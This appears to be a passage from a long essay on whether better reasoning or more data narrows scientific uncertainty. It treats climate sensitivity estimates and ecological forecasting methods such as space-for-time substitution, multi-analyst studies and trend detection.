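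The estimate has held up well. According to The Conversation's *40 years ago, scientists predicted climate change. And hey, they were right*, CO₂ rose by 21 per cent over the next forty years and the planet warmed by 0.66 °C, about what one would expect if doubling CO₂ causes 2.5 °C of warming. This is only a rough check, because other greenhouse gases added to the warming, particles of air pollution (aerosols) offset some of it by reflecting sunlight, and the ocean had not finished warming.

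But the range hardly narrowed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013 after several studies of the recorded warming had pointed to low values. The 2013 report gave the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C a probability of at least 66 per cent.

Better models did not narrow the estimate either. Sensitivity ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in one generation of climate models and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the next. Clouds explain much of the disagreement. Most are smaller than a global model's grid squares, so modellers have to represent them with approximate rules. Charney's group had already warned that adjusting those rules to match today's clouds does not guarantee that the simulated clouds will respond correctly to more CO₂.

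### Combining three kinds of evidence

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, finally produced a much narrower range. They used three kinds of evidence:

- Studies of individual feedbacks, from satellite observations, theory and detailed simulations of clouds.
- The warming since the nineteenth century, compared with the heating that caused it.
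- Past climates, mainly the depth of the last ice age about 20,000 years ago and a warm period about three million years ago.

To see why combining evidence helps, suppose that a thermometer has a typical error of 2 °C. A second thermometer of a different design has the same typical error and gives the same reading. If two independent sources have errors σ₁ and σ₂, the error of the best combined estimate is

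σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

which is 1.4 °C here. Reading the first thermometer twice would not help, because it would probably be wrong by the same amount both times.

The same formula works for λ. Sherwood's team estimated λ at 1.30 with an error of 0.44 from studies of feedbacks, and at 1.07 with an error of 0.55 from recorded warming. Weighting each estimate by the inverse square of its error gives 1.21 with an error of 0.34. With *F* at 4, the feedback studies alone imply a 66 per cent range for *S* of about 2.3 to 4.7 °C, and the two sources together imply 2.6 to 4.6 °C. The lower end rises, but the upper end barely moves because the estimate of λ from recorded warming is smaller.

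Evidence from past climates lowers the upper end of the estimate. If the Earth was 5 °C colder in the ice age, and lower greenhouse gas levels, larger ice sheets and extra dust reduced the heating by 8 watts per square metre, then λ is 8/5, or 1.6, and *S* is 2.5 °C. This is close to the team's best estimate from cold periods. The ice age lasted thousands of years, so the deep ocean had time to adjust. A sensitivity of 6 °C would require both extreme cooling and ice sheets with less than half the effect that most studies find.

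The team multiplied the probabilities from all three sources by Bayes' rule and got a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. It then left out each source in turn. (Its measure of sensitivity covers the first 150 years after a rise in CO₂, and is on average about 6 per cent below the eventual warming.)

| Evidence | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without the feedback studies | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
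| Without the recorded warming | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Everything, with a different prior | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

The last row shows how much the starting assumptions matter. A sensitivity between 2 and 4 °C corresponds to a λ between 1 and 2, and a sensitivity between 4 and 8 °C to a λ between 0.5 and 1. The lower range of sensitivities is therefore twice as probable as the upper one under a prior that treats every value of λ as equally likely, but half as probable under a prior that treats every value of *S* as equally likely. Both priors sound neutral, but the team preferred the first because the second assumes without evidence that the feedbacks tend to cancel each other out.

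In 2021 the IPCC combined similar evidence and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C, the same as Charney's.

Nic Lewis, an independent climate researcher, disputes these figures. He published a reworking of the 2020 assessment, discussed in Skeptical Science's *Climate Sensitivity*, that changed the statistical method and several of the inputs. His central estimate was about 2.2 °C, with a likely range of roughly 1.75 to 2.7 °C. This barely overlaps the original range, so analysts' choices can matter as much as the data when the evidence is this indirect.

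### How much of the progress came from reasoning

The IPCC's 2013 range for climate sensitivity was 3 degrees wide, and the range from Sherwood's team seven years later was 1.3 degrees wide. By the standard-error formula, that much narrowing would normally take about five times as much data, and climate scientists did not collect nearly that much in seven years. Sherwood and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better understanding of the feedbacks and to combining the evidence in a way researchers had not been ready to before.

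The factor of five is too high, however. The IPCC had given its old range a probability of "at least" 66 per cent, and the new calculation put the probability of that same range at 93 per cent. Part of the narrowing came from stating more exactly what scientists already had reason to believe.

A brilliant reasoner could not have done the same work in 1979. The planet had warmed much less by then, and nobody had published the long ice-core records of atmospheric CO₂ during past ice ages. Charney's group noted that no cloud observations were detailed enough to test the models. The group had only the first kind of evidence, which alone gives a range of about 2.3 to 4.7 °C even with what scientists knew about feedbacks in 2020, some of which came from satellites launched after 1979. Better reasoning at the time might have raised the lower end of Charney's range, but it could hardly have lowered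 the upper end without new data or a far better simulation of clouds.

### Errors that the sources may share

The calculation assumes that the three sources of evidence are independent, but scientists use the same climate models to interpret all three. Modellers also know how much the planet has warmed, and may have discarded models that failed to match it. To reduce this dependence, Sherwood's team used observations and detailed cloud simulations as well as global models, and did not count the models' own sensitivities as evidence. The team also argued that some shared errors would cancel. For example, if scientists overestimate how much aerosols cool the planet, they will overestimate *S* from recorded warming but underestimate it from the dusty ice age.

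The most serious shared error concerns where the ocean has warmed. In recent decades the already warm western Pacific has warmed more than the cooler east. Warm water in the west heats the air high above the tropics, while cool water in the east keeps the air near the surface cool. This contrast favours low clouds in the east, which reflect sunlight. If the east eventually catches up, as models predict, those clouds will thin and the planet will warm more per unit of heating than it has so far.

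Sherwood and colleagues therefore lowered the λ implied by the recorded warming by 0.5, with an error of 0.3. If the record appears to show a λ of 1.6, the correction raises the implied sensitivity from 2.5 to 3.6 °C. It may also explain why studies of recorded warming had given such low sensitivities before the IPCC's 2013 report. But the 0.5 figure comes from only six model experiments, and no model of that generation fully reproduced the observed pattern. If the pattern is a lasting response to CO₂, both the feedback studies and the corrected warming record overestimate the sensitivity. The team tested the effect of such a shared error in a simplified calculation that left out evidence from past climates, and the 90 per cent range widened only from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C.

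Another way to narrow the range is to look for an emergent constraint, a feature of today's climate that correlates with sensitivity across many models. For instance, if the more sensitive models all have fewer low clouds in some region, measuring the real clouds there suggests which models to trust. This resembles a clever reanalysis because an ordinary measurement of today's climate seems to help predict warming far in the future.

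Researchers can also easily find such patterns by accident. With 30 independent models, a correlation above 0.36 in either direction arises by chance 5 per cent of the time, so researchers who try 200 features should expect about ten false discoveries. Many models also share computer code, which makes the effective sample size smaller than 30. In 2020 Manuel Schlund and colleagues tested 11 published constraints, most of them derived from older models, on the next generation of models and found that the relationships were generally weaker. Sherwood's team left emergent constraints out of its main calculation because it doubted that they were independent of the other evidence. Adding them raised both ends of the range by only 0.1 °C.

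### The satellite record of Earth's energy imbalance

Since the turn of the century, satellites have measured how much sunlight the Earth reflects and how much heat it radiates. Subtracting both from the incoming sunlight gives the energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet is gaining heat. In *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades*, Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues report that the imbalance reached 1.8 watts per square metre in 2023, twice what climate models had predicted. It fell in 2024, after an El Niño, but they have little doubt that the rise exceeds the natural variability in the models.

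The extra heat comes mostly from the Earth reflecting less sunlight. Mauritsen and colleagues say nobody knows the main cause. Cleaner air may have reduced the cooling from aerosols, the models may have the wrong pattern of ocean warming, or the cause may be something else.

The imbalance *N* bears on climate sensitivity through the equation

*N* = *F*ₜ − λ*T*

where *F*ₜ is now the total heating from human and natural causes and *T* is the warming so far. Surface temperature rose by about 0.6 °C from 2001 to 2024. Suppose that the imbalance rose by 0.9 watts over that time and the heating by 1.6. λ is then (1.6 − 0.9)/0.6, or 1.17, and the sensitivity is 3.4 °C. If the heating rose by only 1.3 watts, λ is 0.67 and the sensitivity is 6 °C. The effect of aerosols on clouds is uncertain enough to make a difference of that size. Measuring the imbalance more precisely would not settle the question,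 because the equation has two unknowns. This is an identification problem, and solving it requires separate evidence about aerosols.

*Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compared the satellite record of the energy imbalance with many climate models. Models with low sensitivity failed to reproduce the trend from 2001 to 2023. They did especially badly on its two parts, the growth in absorbed sunlight and the growth in heat radiated to space. These partly offset each other, so a model can get the total nearly right with both parts wrong.

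If this result holds, it is good evidence against the lower end of the range. But it is a relationship across a set of models, and could weaken in the next generation of models, as other emergent constraints have. A model might also fail the test because of how it represents aerosols rather than because of its sensitivity. Earlier researchers gave less weight to the most sensitive models because those models warmed more than the temperature record shows. Together, the two tests make the middle of the range look most plausible.

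Observations of the imbalance can improve forecasts even while its cause is in doubt. *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization* (2026) uses them to narrow projections of future heat gain and finds that the trend is very unlikely to start reversing before the early 2040s, even if emissions stay low. That is more than ten years later than earlier estimates suggested.

Continuing the record will take new satellites. Successive instruments must overlap in orbit so that scientists can calibrate one against the next, and a gap would make it hard to tell a real change from a difference between instruments. Mauritsen and colleagues warn that Libera, an instrument due for launch in 2027, may be the only one left within a decade. As of 2025, there were no formal plans to replace it.

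### How much another thirty years would help

The warming signal gets clearer each year. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* puts human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, with temperatures now rising by 0.27 °C per decade. Cleaner air should also make the effect of CO₂ easier to separate from that of aerosols.

Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, estimated how quickly new observations will narrow the range for climate sensitivity. They used a simple climate model to generate artificial observations of surface temperature and ocean heat from 2020 to 2050, then tried to recover the sensitivity they had put in. When the true value was 3 °C, thirty years of observations narrowed the 90 per cent range by 42 per cent. The 2020 assessment narrowed the IPCC's earlier range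 by 57 per cent without waiting for further warming, although the earlier range was loose, which exaggerates that figure.

If the true sensitivity is about 5 °C, waiting helps much less. Even with observations up to 2100, the 90 per cent range was still 2.9 degrees wide. The reason is that the upper ocean responds to heating within about ten years, but the deep ocean takes about two hundred. While the deep ocean is still cold, it draws heat away from the surface. In its simplest form, the model gives the warming at the moment when steadily rising CO₂ has doubled as

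*F* / (λ + γ)

where γ measures how readily heat passes into the deep ocean. Suppose that γ is 0.7. With λ at 1.3, the planet has warmed by 2.0 °C at the time of doubling and will eventually warm by 3.1 °C. With λ at 0.8, the figures are 2.7 and 5.0 °C. A difference of almost two degrees in the final warming shows up as only 0.7 degrees in the warming that people can observe this century.

This is less of a problem for anyone planning for 2100. In the same experiment, with a true sensitivity of 3 °C, observations up to 2050 cut the uncertainty in end-of-century warming from 1.6 °C to about 0.5 °C. These results are probably optimistic, because Bauer's team analysed its artificial observations with the same model that produced them. The real climate has shifting patterns of ocean warming and may have processes that the model lacks.

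### AI emulators and finer simulations

An AI climate emulator is a fast model trained on a slower climate model's output, a weather reanalysis dataset such as ERA5, or both. Emulators could help researchers work out how probable the observations are under each possible sensitivity. A conventional climate model can take months to simulate a few centuries on a supercomputer, so researchers can try only a few versions. With a good emulator, they could try thousands of settings for clouds and aerosols and keep those that fit the warming record, satellite data and evidence from the ice age.

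An emulator trained on a climate model learns that model's sensitivity. If the model warms by 5.6 °C when CO₂ doubles, a perfect emulator of it will too, whether or not the real planet would.

Training on ERA5 avoids this problem, but the dataset contains no examples of doubled CO₂. The emulator therefore has to extrapolate, as the weather models did for cyclones stronger than any in their training data. CO₂ and temperature have also risen together throughout the record, which makes it hard for a model to learn their separate effects.

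Small errors that hardly affect a ten-day forecast can ruin a century-long simulation. If an emulator creates 0.5 watts per square metre out of nothing and λ is 1.2, it will eventually warm by 0.4 °C with no change in CO₂. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for both physical and AI climate models, checks for this by running each model under pre-industrial conditions and examining the last 100 years of the run. A good model should have an average energy imbalance close to zero and little drift from decade to decade. A model that passes is stable but may still have the wrong sensitivity.

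Finer simulations address the uncertainty about clouds more directly. The equations that govern moving air are well known, and a model with small enough grid squares can use them to calculate the circulation inside a cloud instead of relying on approximate rules. But making the squares ten times narrower takes about a thousand times as much computation, because the model needs 100 times as many squares and time steps about ten times shorter. Going from 100 kilometres to 100 metres takes about a billion times as much, before adding more vertical layers. Scientists already run such simulations for small patches of sky, and Sherwood's team used them as evidence about feedbacks. AI could learn from those simulations how clouds behave and supply better rules to global models. Computation can replace some observation this way, but droplets and ice crystals are still too small to simulate individually,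 and scientists need measurements to describe how they form.

Scientists still have to test any improved model against the Earth, and the present warming is a single, unfinished experiment. CO₂ is about 50 per cent above its pre-industrial level, and the deep ocean is far from adjusted. Two models can match everything observed so far and still predict different final temperatures.

Past climates are the only other experiments available, and the evidence about them is indirect. About 56 million years ago, a huge release of carbon warmed the planet by roughly 5 °C. Sherwood and colleagues analysed this event but left it out of their final range because they had little basis for judging how different the feedbacks were on a much hotter planet with different continents. They think better estimates of the temperature and ice sheets of the last ice age could lower the upper end of the range further.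 Some of the data for those estimates could come from new measurements of old ice and sediment, which scientists can make without waiting for the planet to warm.

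## Ecology: using places as a substitute for time

A ponderosa pine can live for hundreds of years, so a forest may need many decades to respond fully to a warmer climate. Instead of waiting, ecologists often compare places. If a tree species grows faster in warm valleys than on cold slopes, they predict that trees on the cold slopes will grow faster as the slopes warm. They call this space-for-time substitution. According to *Climate change, adaptation, and phenotypic plasticity*, it is the most common basis, and sometimes the only one, for inferring how a changing environment affects some groups, such as fish and amphibians.

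### What the comparison assumes

Suppose that a tree's growth depends on the average temperature where it stands and on how far each year departs from that average:

growth = *a* + *b* × (average temperature) + *c* × (this year's temperature − average temperature)

Ecologists estimate *b* by comparing places and *c* by comparing years in one place. Space-for-time substitution uses *b* to predict what will happen when a place warms. This requires several assumptions:

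- Temperature causes the differences between the places. Warm valleys may also have deeper soil or fewer competing trees.
- Trees everywhere respond to warming in the same way. If each population has adapted to its own climate, any change could harm it.
- The forest has time to adjust. The trees in a warm valley may descend from many generations that lived there.
- The future climate resembles one that already exists somewhere. Otherwise the prediction is an extrapolation.

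The first assumption has the same identification problem as the hormone therapy records, because warm places differ from cold ones in more than temperature.

### Ponderosa pine

Perret, Evans and Sax (2023, *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response*) tested the method on ponderosa pine, which grows across western North America in climates whose average temperatures span about 15 degrees. The region's climate was fairly stable for much of the twentieth century, then began to warm steadily in the early 1980s, so the team could make predictions from the stable period and check them against the warming that followed.

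In 2018 the researchers drilled cores from the trunks of pines across the western United States. They sampled every suitable tree in a plot so that the sample would represent the whole population, whereas tree-ring researchers often choose trees they expect to be sensitive to climate. The team got usable growth records for 339 trees at 23 sites. It converted each ring's width into the area of wood added that year, because a ring of a given width contains more wood on a thick trunk than on a thin one.

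The researchers then fitted a statistical model to growth from 1900 to 1982. It estimated the effects of differences between places and between years, and accounted for each tree's size. They used each effect separately to predict growth from 1982 to 2015.

Trees grew faster in warmer places but slower in warmer years, so the comparison between places predicted that warming would speed up growth, while the comparison between years predicted that it would slow growth. Growth slowed, and the predictions from yearly variation matched it well. Where a site had warmed by more than about half a degree, the predictions from places tended to rise when actual growth fell. The two comparisons agreed on the direction of rain's effect, since trees grew faster in wetter places and slightly faster in wetter years.

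The gap widens in forecasts for the rest of the century. If greenhouse gas emissions are very high, comparing places implies that growth will increase by up to 300 per cent, while comparing years implies that most populations will grow more slowly.

In the University of Arizona's *Scientists might be using a flawed strategy to predict how species will fare under climate change*, Evans attributes the contradiction to the slow pace of evolution. The rings of one tree show how a tree with fixed genes responds to different years, while differences between places also reflect long adaptation to each place's average climate. Better-adapted trees could spread into a warming area, but Evans thinks the climate is changing too fast for that. Perret and colleagues also mention soil, competition and land management as possible reasons why comparisons between places can mislead.

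"Ponderosa pine" may cover several species. The team separated the Pacific trees from the inland ones, but the contradiction remained. Every population grew more slowly in years that were warmer than usual for its site.

This is strong evidence that the substitution can fail within a few decades, but it concerns the growth of one kind of tree. It does not directly test species distribution models, which use the climate where a species lives now to predict where it will live later. The comparison between years could also fail if severe droughts harm trees more than past dry years did. Growth in some of the populations had already slowed more than this comparison predicted.

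The better forecast did not require an 80-year wait, because the trees contained a record of those years. The researchers still had to drill into the trees and measure the old wood. A clever reasoner could have suggested this measurement, but could not have learned its result from maps of where pines grow well.

### When places do predict change

Substituting places for time worked in one study of Florida's Everglades. In *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models*, Banet and Trexler (2013) predicted how the numbers of a small fish, the bluefin killifish, would change when the marsh dried out. Models built from differences between sites did about as well as models built from changes over time, and sometimes better. They worked best within the range of conditions in the original data. After comparing their results with other studies, Banet and Trexler suggested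 that the method works best where sites have similar species, animals can move easily between sites, and populations respond quickly.

Phenology, the timing of seasonal events such as flowering, also seems to suit the method. *Phenological responses to temperature are similar across spatial and temporal gradients* used long-term European data to reach the conclusion in its title. A plant can flower earlier in a warm spring without evolution or the arrival of new plants.

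Birds are less predictable. *Decomposing the spatial and temporal effects of climate on bird populations in northern European mountains* analysed counts of 39 species from 1996 to 2018. The effects of climate across places and over time differed in direction, both between and within species, which suggests some responses are fast and others slow.

The importance of speed is easy to see in a simple model. Suppose that a population responds to one degree of warming at first by *c*, as in a warm year, and gradually approaches *b*, the difference between places. After *t* years the effect is

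*c* + (*b* − *c*)(1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

where τ measures how slowly the population adjusts through evolution and migration. Suppose that *c* is −50 units of growth, *b* is +100, and τ is 200 years, as it might be for a tree. After 30 years the effect is still −29, and it does not become positive for about 81 years. If τ is one year, as it might be for a small fish, the effect reaches +99 within five years. Both methods use correct numbers here, but they answer questions about different periods. If soil causes the difference between places, however, the effect never approaches *b*.

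A global study of forests found a conflict in the opposite direction from the one in the pines. In *Divergent Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities of Forest Biomass to Climate*, Yang and Anderegg (2026) used satellite estimates of the weight of living wood from 2000 to 2019. Differences between nearby places implied that climate change would reduce this biomass by 2100, while changes over time implied a slight increase. Climate models that simulate vegetation predicted a much larger increase, probably in part because they assume that extra carbon dioxide helps trees grow.

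The two studies may disagree partly because tree rings mostly record the growth of trees that survived, while biomass also depends on deaths and new seedlings. Yang and Anderegg think the comparison between places should in theory be more reliable over long periods, when forests have had time to adjust, but they say this is hard to test directly. The pine study favours the comparison between years for the next few decades, but nobody has a comparable test for the next two centuries.

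### One dataset and 174 teams

Ecologists can also disagree when they have the same data. For *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Gould, Fraser and colleagues recruited 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists to answer a set question using one of two unpublished datasets.

The first question was how much competition with siblings affects the growth of young blue tits. Researchers near Oxford had moved chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller, and the dataset included 3,720 chicks. The second question was how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. For this one, researchers had only recorded what was growing in 351 plots in Victoria, Australia.

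| Teams' conclusion | Blue tits | Eucalyptus |
|---|---|---|
| Negative effect | 64 | 18 |
| Mixed | 5 | 8 |
| No effect found | 5 | 31 |
| Positive effect | 0 | 6 |

Most of the blue tit teams agreed that chicks with more siblings grow less, but their estimates of the effect ranged from −1.55 to 0.38 on a scale similar to a correlation, with an average of −0.35. Of the 79 estimates for eucalyptus, 53 were compatible with no effect. The other 26 had confidence intervals that excluded zero, and of these 15 were negative and 11 were positive. When Gould and colleagues asked the eucalyptus teams to predict the number of seedlings under one set of conditions, the answers ranged from 0.04 to 27 per plot.

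### Whether more skill would narrow the spread

Gould's team asked other scientists to review each analysis without seeing its results. Poorly rated analyses were no further from the average answer than well-rated ones. The team also left out various analyses and measured how much the remaining estimates varied beyond what sampling error would normally produce.

| Estimates included | Variance, blue tits | Variance, eucalyptus |
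|---|---|---|
| All | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Without the two highest and two lowest | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Without analyses that any reviewer called unpublishable | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Only teams with a member who claimed high statistical skill | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Removing bad analyses made a big difference for eucalyptus, apparently because it removed one extreme estimate. Several of the extreme estimates came from teams that used only a small part of the data, in one case 18 of 351 plots. For blue tits, neither the reviews nor the claimed skill made much difference. The remaining variance of 0.08 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.28, almost as large as the average effect.

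These are poor measures of skill, however. The reviewers hardly agreed with one another, and the analysts rated their own expertise. Some contrary evidence comes from an earlier study in which 29 teams tested whether footballers with darker skin receive more red cards. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* cites a reanalysis that found teams' results were more alike when their peers had more confidence in them.

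Better analysts would avoid some of the errors. The highest and lowest blue tit estimates came from the same person, who used almost the same model for the chicks' weight and for the length of a leg bone. The model included both the number of chicks just after the researchers rearranged the broods and the number alive at 14 days. These two numbers had a correlation of 0.89, so the model could hardly separate their effects, and a small difference in the data reversed the answer. Competition may also kill chicks, so adjusting for the number of survivors can hide part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. But leaving out all the models with both numbers reduced the variance only from 0.08 to 0.07.

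Much of the disagreement probably arose because the question was ambiguous. "Growth" could mean weight or bone length, and "competition" could mean the number of chicks in the nest or the change the researchers had made to it. Gould and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation, and say that their questions were about as specific as ecologists' questions usually are. A stricter protocol, like those for emulating trials from health records, would make teams answer the same question, but it would not show that the other questions were wrong.

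An analyst can also run every reasonable version of an analysis and report the whole range of answers, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. This can take thousands of models, but AI agents could make that easy. Someone still has to decide which versions are reasonable, and a wide range of answers is sometimes the correct result.

Counting how many teams found a "significant" effect can exaggerate their disagreement. In an earlier project, 73 teams studying whether immigration reduces public support for social policies reported significant effects in both directions. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90 per cent of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037, so nearly all were close to zero. The eucalyptus result is similar once the extreme estimates are removed.

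More skill would probably help most with the blue tits, because the researchers had changed the brood sizes experimentally. A good analyst can compare the enlarged broods with the reduced ones and get a fairly direct estimate of the effect. In the eucalyptus study, nobody had changed the grass, so other causes, such as shade, could affect both grass and seedlings. Even perfect analysts might disagree about which of these causes to allow for.

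### Years needed to detect a decline

Ecologists often want to know something simpler, such as whether a population is shrinking. Animal numbers go up and down for many reasons, so a few years of decline prove little. White (2019), in *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, examined 822 populations of vertebrates, mostly birds, with at least 35 years of counts each. White tested shorter stretches of each record to find how many years of counts gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting a trend. The average was 15.9 years. About 72 per cent of the populations needed at least 10 years, and 31 per cent at least 20.

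A simple formula gives similar figures. If a population changes by a proportion *b* each year, and the yearly counts scatter independently around the trend by a proportion σ, the number of years needed is about

*n* ≈ (94σ²/*b*²)^(1/3)

for the same 80 per cent chance and the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives. With a decline of 3 per cent a year and a scatter of 20 per cent, this comes to 16 years. By then, 39 per cent of the animals have gone.

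A better analyst can shorten the wait by explaining some of the scatter, perhaps with records of weather or food. Explaining three quarters of the variance halves the scatter to 10 per cent and cuts the wait from 16 years to 10. Cutting it to five years would require explaining about 97 per cent of the variance.

More intensive observation does not always help either. *Survey design for broad-scale, territory-based occupancy monitoring of a raptor* simulated surveys of ferruginous hawks. In a 10-year survey, raising the number of visits from two to six did not bring the chance of detecting a decline up to 80 per cent. Extending the survey to 20 years did, when the decline was as large as 20 per cent.

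Conservationists may therefore have to act before they are sure. *Population ecology and the management of whale watching operations on a data-deficient dolphin population* calculates that a decline at the small rate of change observed would take 12 to 15 years to detect, by which time about a fifth of the dolphins would have disappeared. Greater intelligence could help people decide well under this uncertainty, even if it cannot remove it.

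### Complex forecasts against simple averages

Some ecological forecasts can be checked within weeks. Entrants in a public contest based on data from the National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON), an American monitoring programme, predict conditions before anyone has measured them. Olsson, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*, analysed the 2023 forecasts of water temperature and dissolved oxygen in seven lakes, made up to 30 days ahead. They compared each model with a simple baseline, the average for the same day of the year in previous years.

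Only ten of the 29 temperature models and six of the 15 oxygen models beat that average. The best temperature forecasts came from a model based on the physics of lakes. All three machine-learning models for temperature also beat the average, but only one of the 13 models classed as empirical by their entrants did. The lakes had three to seven years of records, and a physical model can do more with a short record because it already includes the laws of heat.

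Most of the successful models lost their advantage when forecasting between 15 and 25 days ahead. Nearly all of them relied on forecasts of air temperature, which chaos makes unreliable after about two weeks. The models' advantage was largest at the lakes where conditions were least like those of earlier years. This is encouraging because lake managers most need forecasts when conditions are unusual.

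Forecasting living things can be even harder. *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices* compared six ways of predicting the number of bird species at sites across the United States. None was consistently more accurate than assuming that the number at each site would stay the same. According to the study, early weather forecasts were also worse than simple baselines, and improved partly because forecasters published so many and could learn from the errors. Ecologists could do the same, but they can check a forecast of next year's birds only once a year, while weather forecasters can check theirs every day.

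Complex models do sometimes forecast better than simple ones. *A Regionally Determined Climate-Informed West Nile Virus Forecast Technique* used climate to predict cases of West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread. Across the United States, its forecasts scored about 19 per cent better than a baseline built from past case numbers, or 22 per cent with two climate variables.

### New measurements from old recordings

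AI has probably helped ecologists most by examining recordings that people had no time to examine themselves. Automatic cameras in the Serengeti, for example, had taken 3.2 million pictures that volunteers labelled. In 2018 Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify the animals in 99.3 per cent of the pictures as accurately as the volunteers, which would save more than eight years of full-time work. Similar programs can identify birds from sound recordings.

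If microphones have run in a forest for 20 years, a program can produce 20 years of bird counts in a few days, which can spare ecologists a long wait. But these counts are new measurements, and they are possible only because somebody put the microphones there.

Errors in the counts can also look like real changes. If a program recognises birds better in the clearer recordings from newer microphones, its counts will rise even if the bird population does not. Researchers can correct for this by checking a random sample of recordings from each year by hand, as in prediction-powered inference. Satellite archives have a similar weakness. Yang and Anderegg note that satellite estimates of biomass are better at showing large differences between regions than small changes from year to year, and ecologists need to measure those small changes to avoid relying on space-for-time substitution.

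AI can also reduce the number of sightings needed to map where a species lives. In *Combining Observational Data and Language for Species Range Estimation* (2024), Max Hamilton and colleagues trained a model on millions of sightings by volunteers and on Wikipedia's descriptions of species and their habitats. They tested it on species whose sightings were left out of its training data. Its maps from a written description alone were about as accurate as maps made from tens of sightings. Adding a few sightings to the description improved the maps.

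Prior knowledge does replace data here, with one description doing the job of tens of sightings. But naturalists had to observe the species to write those descriptions. Testing a map also requires knowing where the species lives, so the test species were better known than many that conservationists worry about. A beetle that scientists have collected twice is unlikely to have a detailed Wikipedia page. And the maps show only where species live today. To predict where they will live in a warmer climate, ecologists would have to make the same assumption that failed for ponderosa pine, or follow the species long enough to see how they respond.
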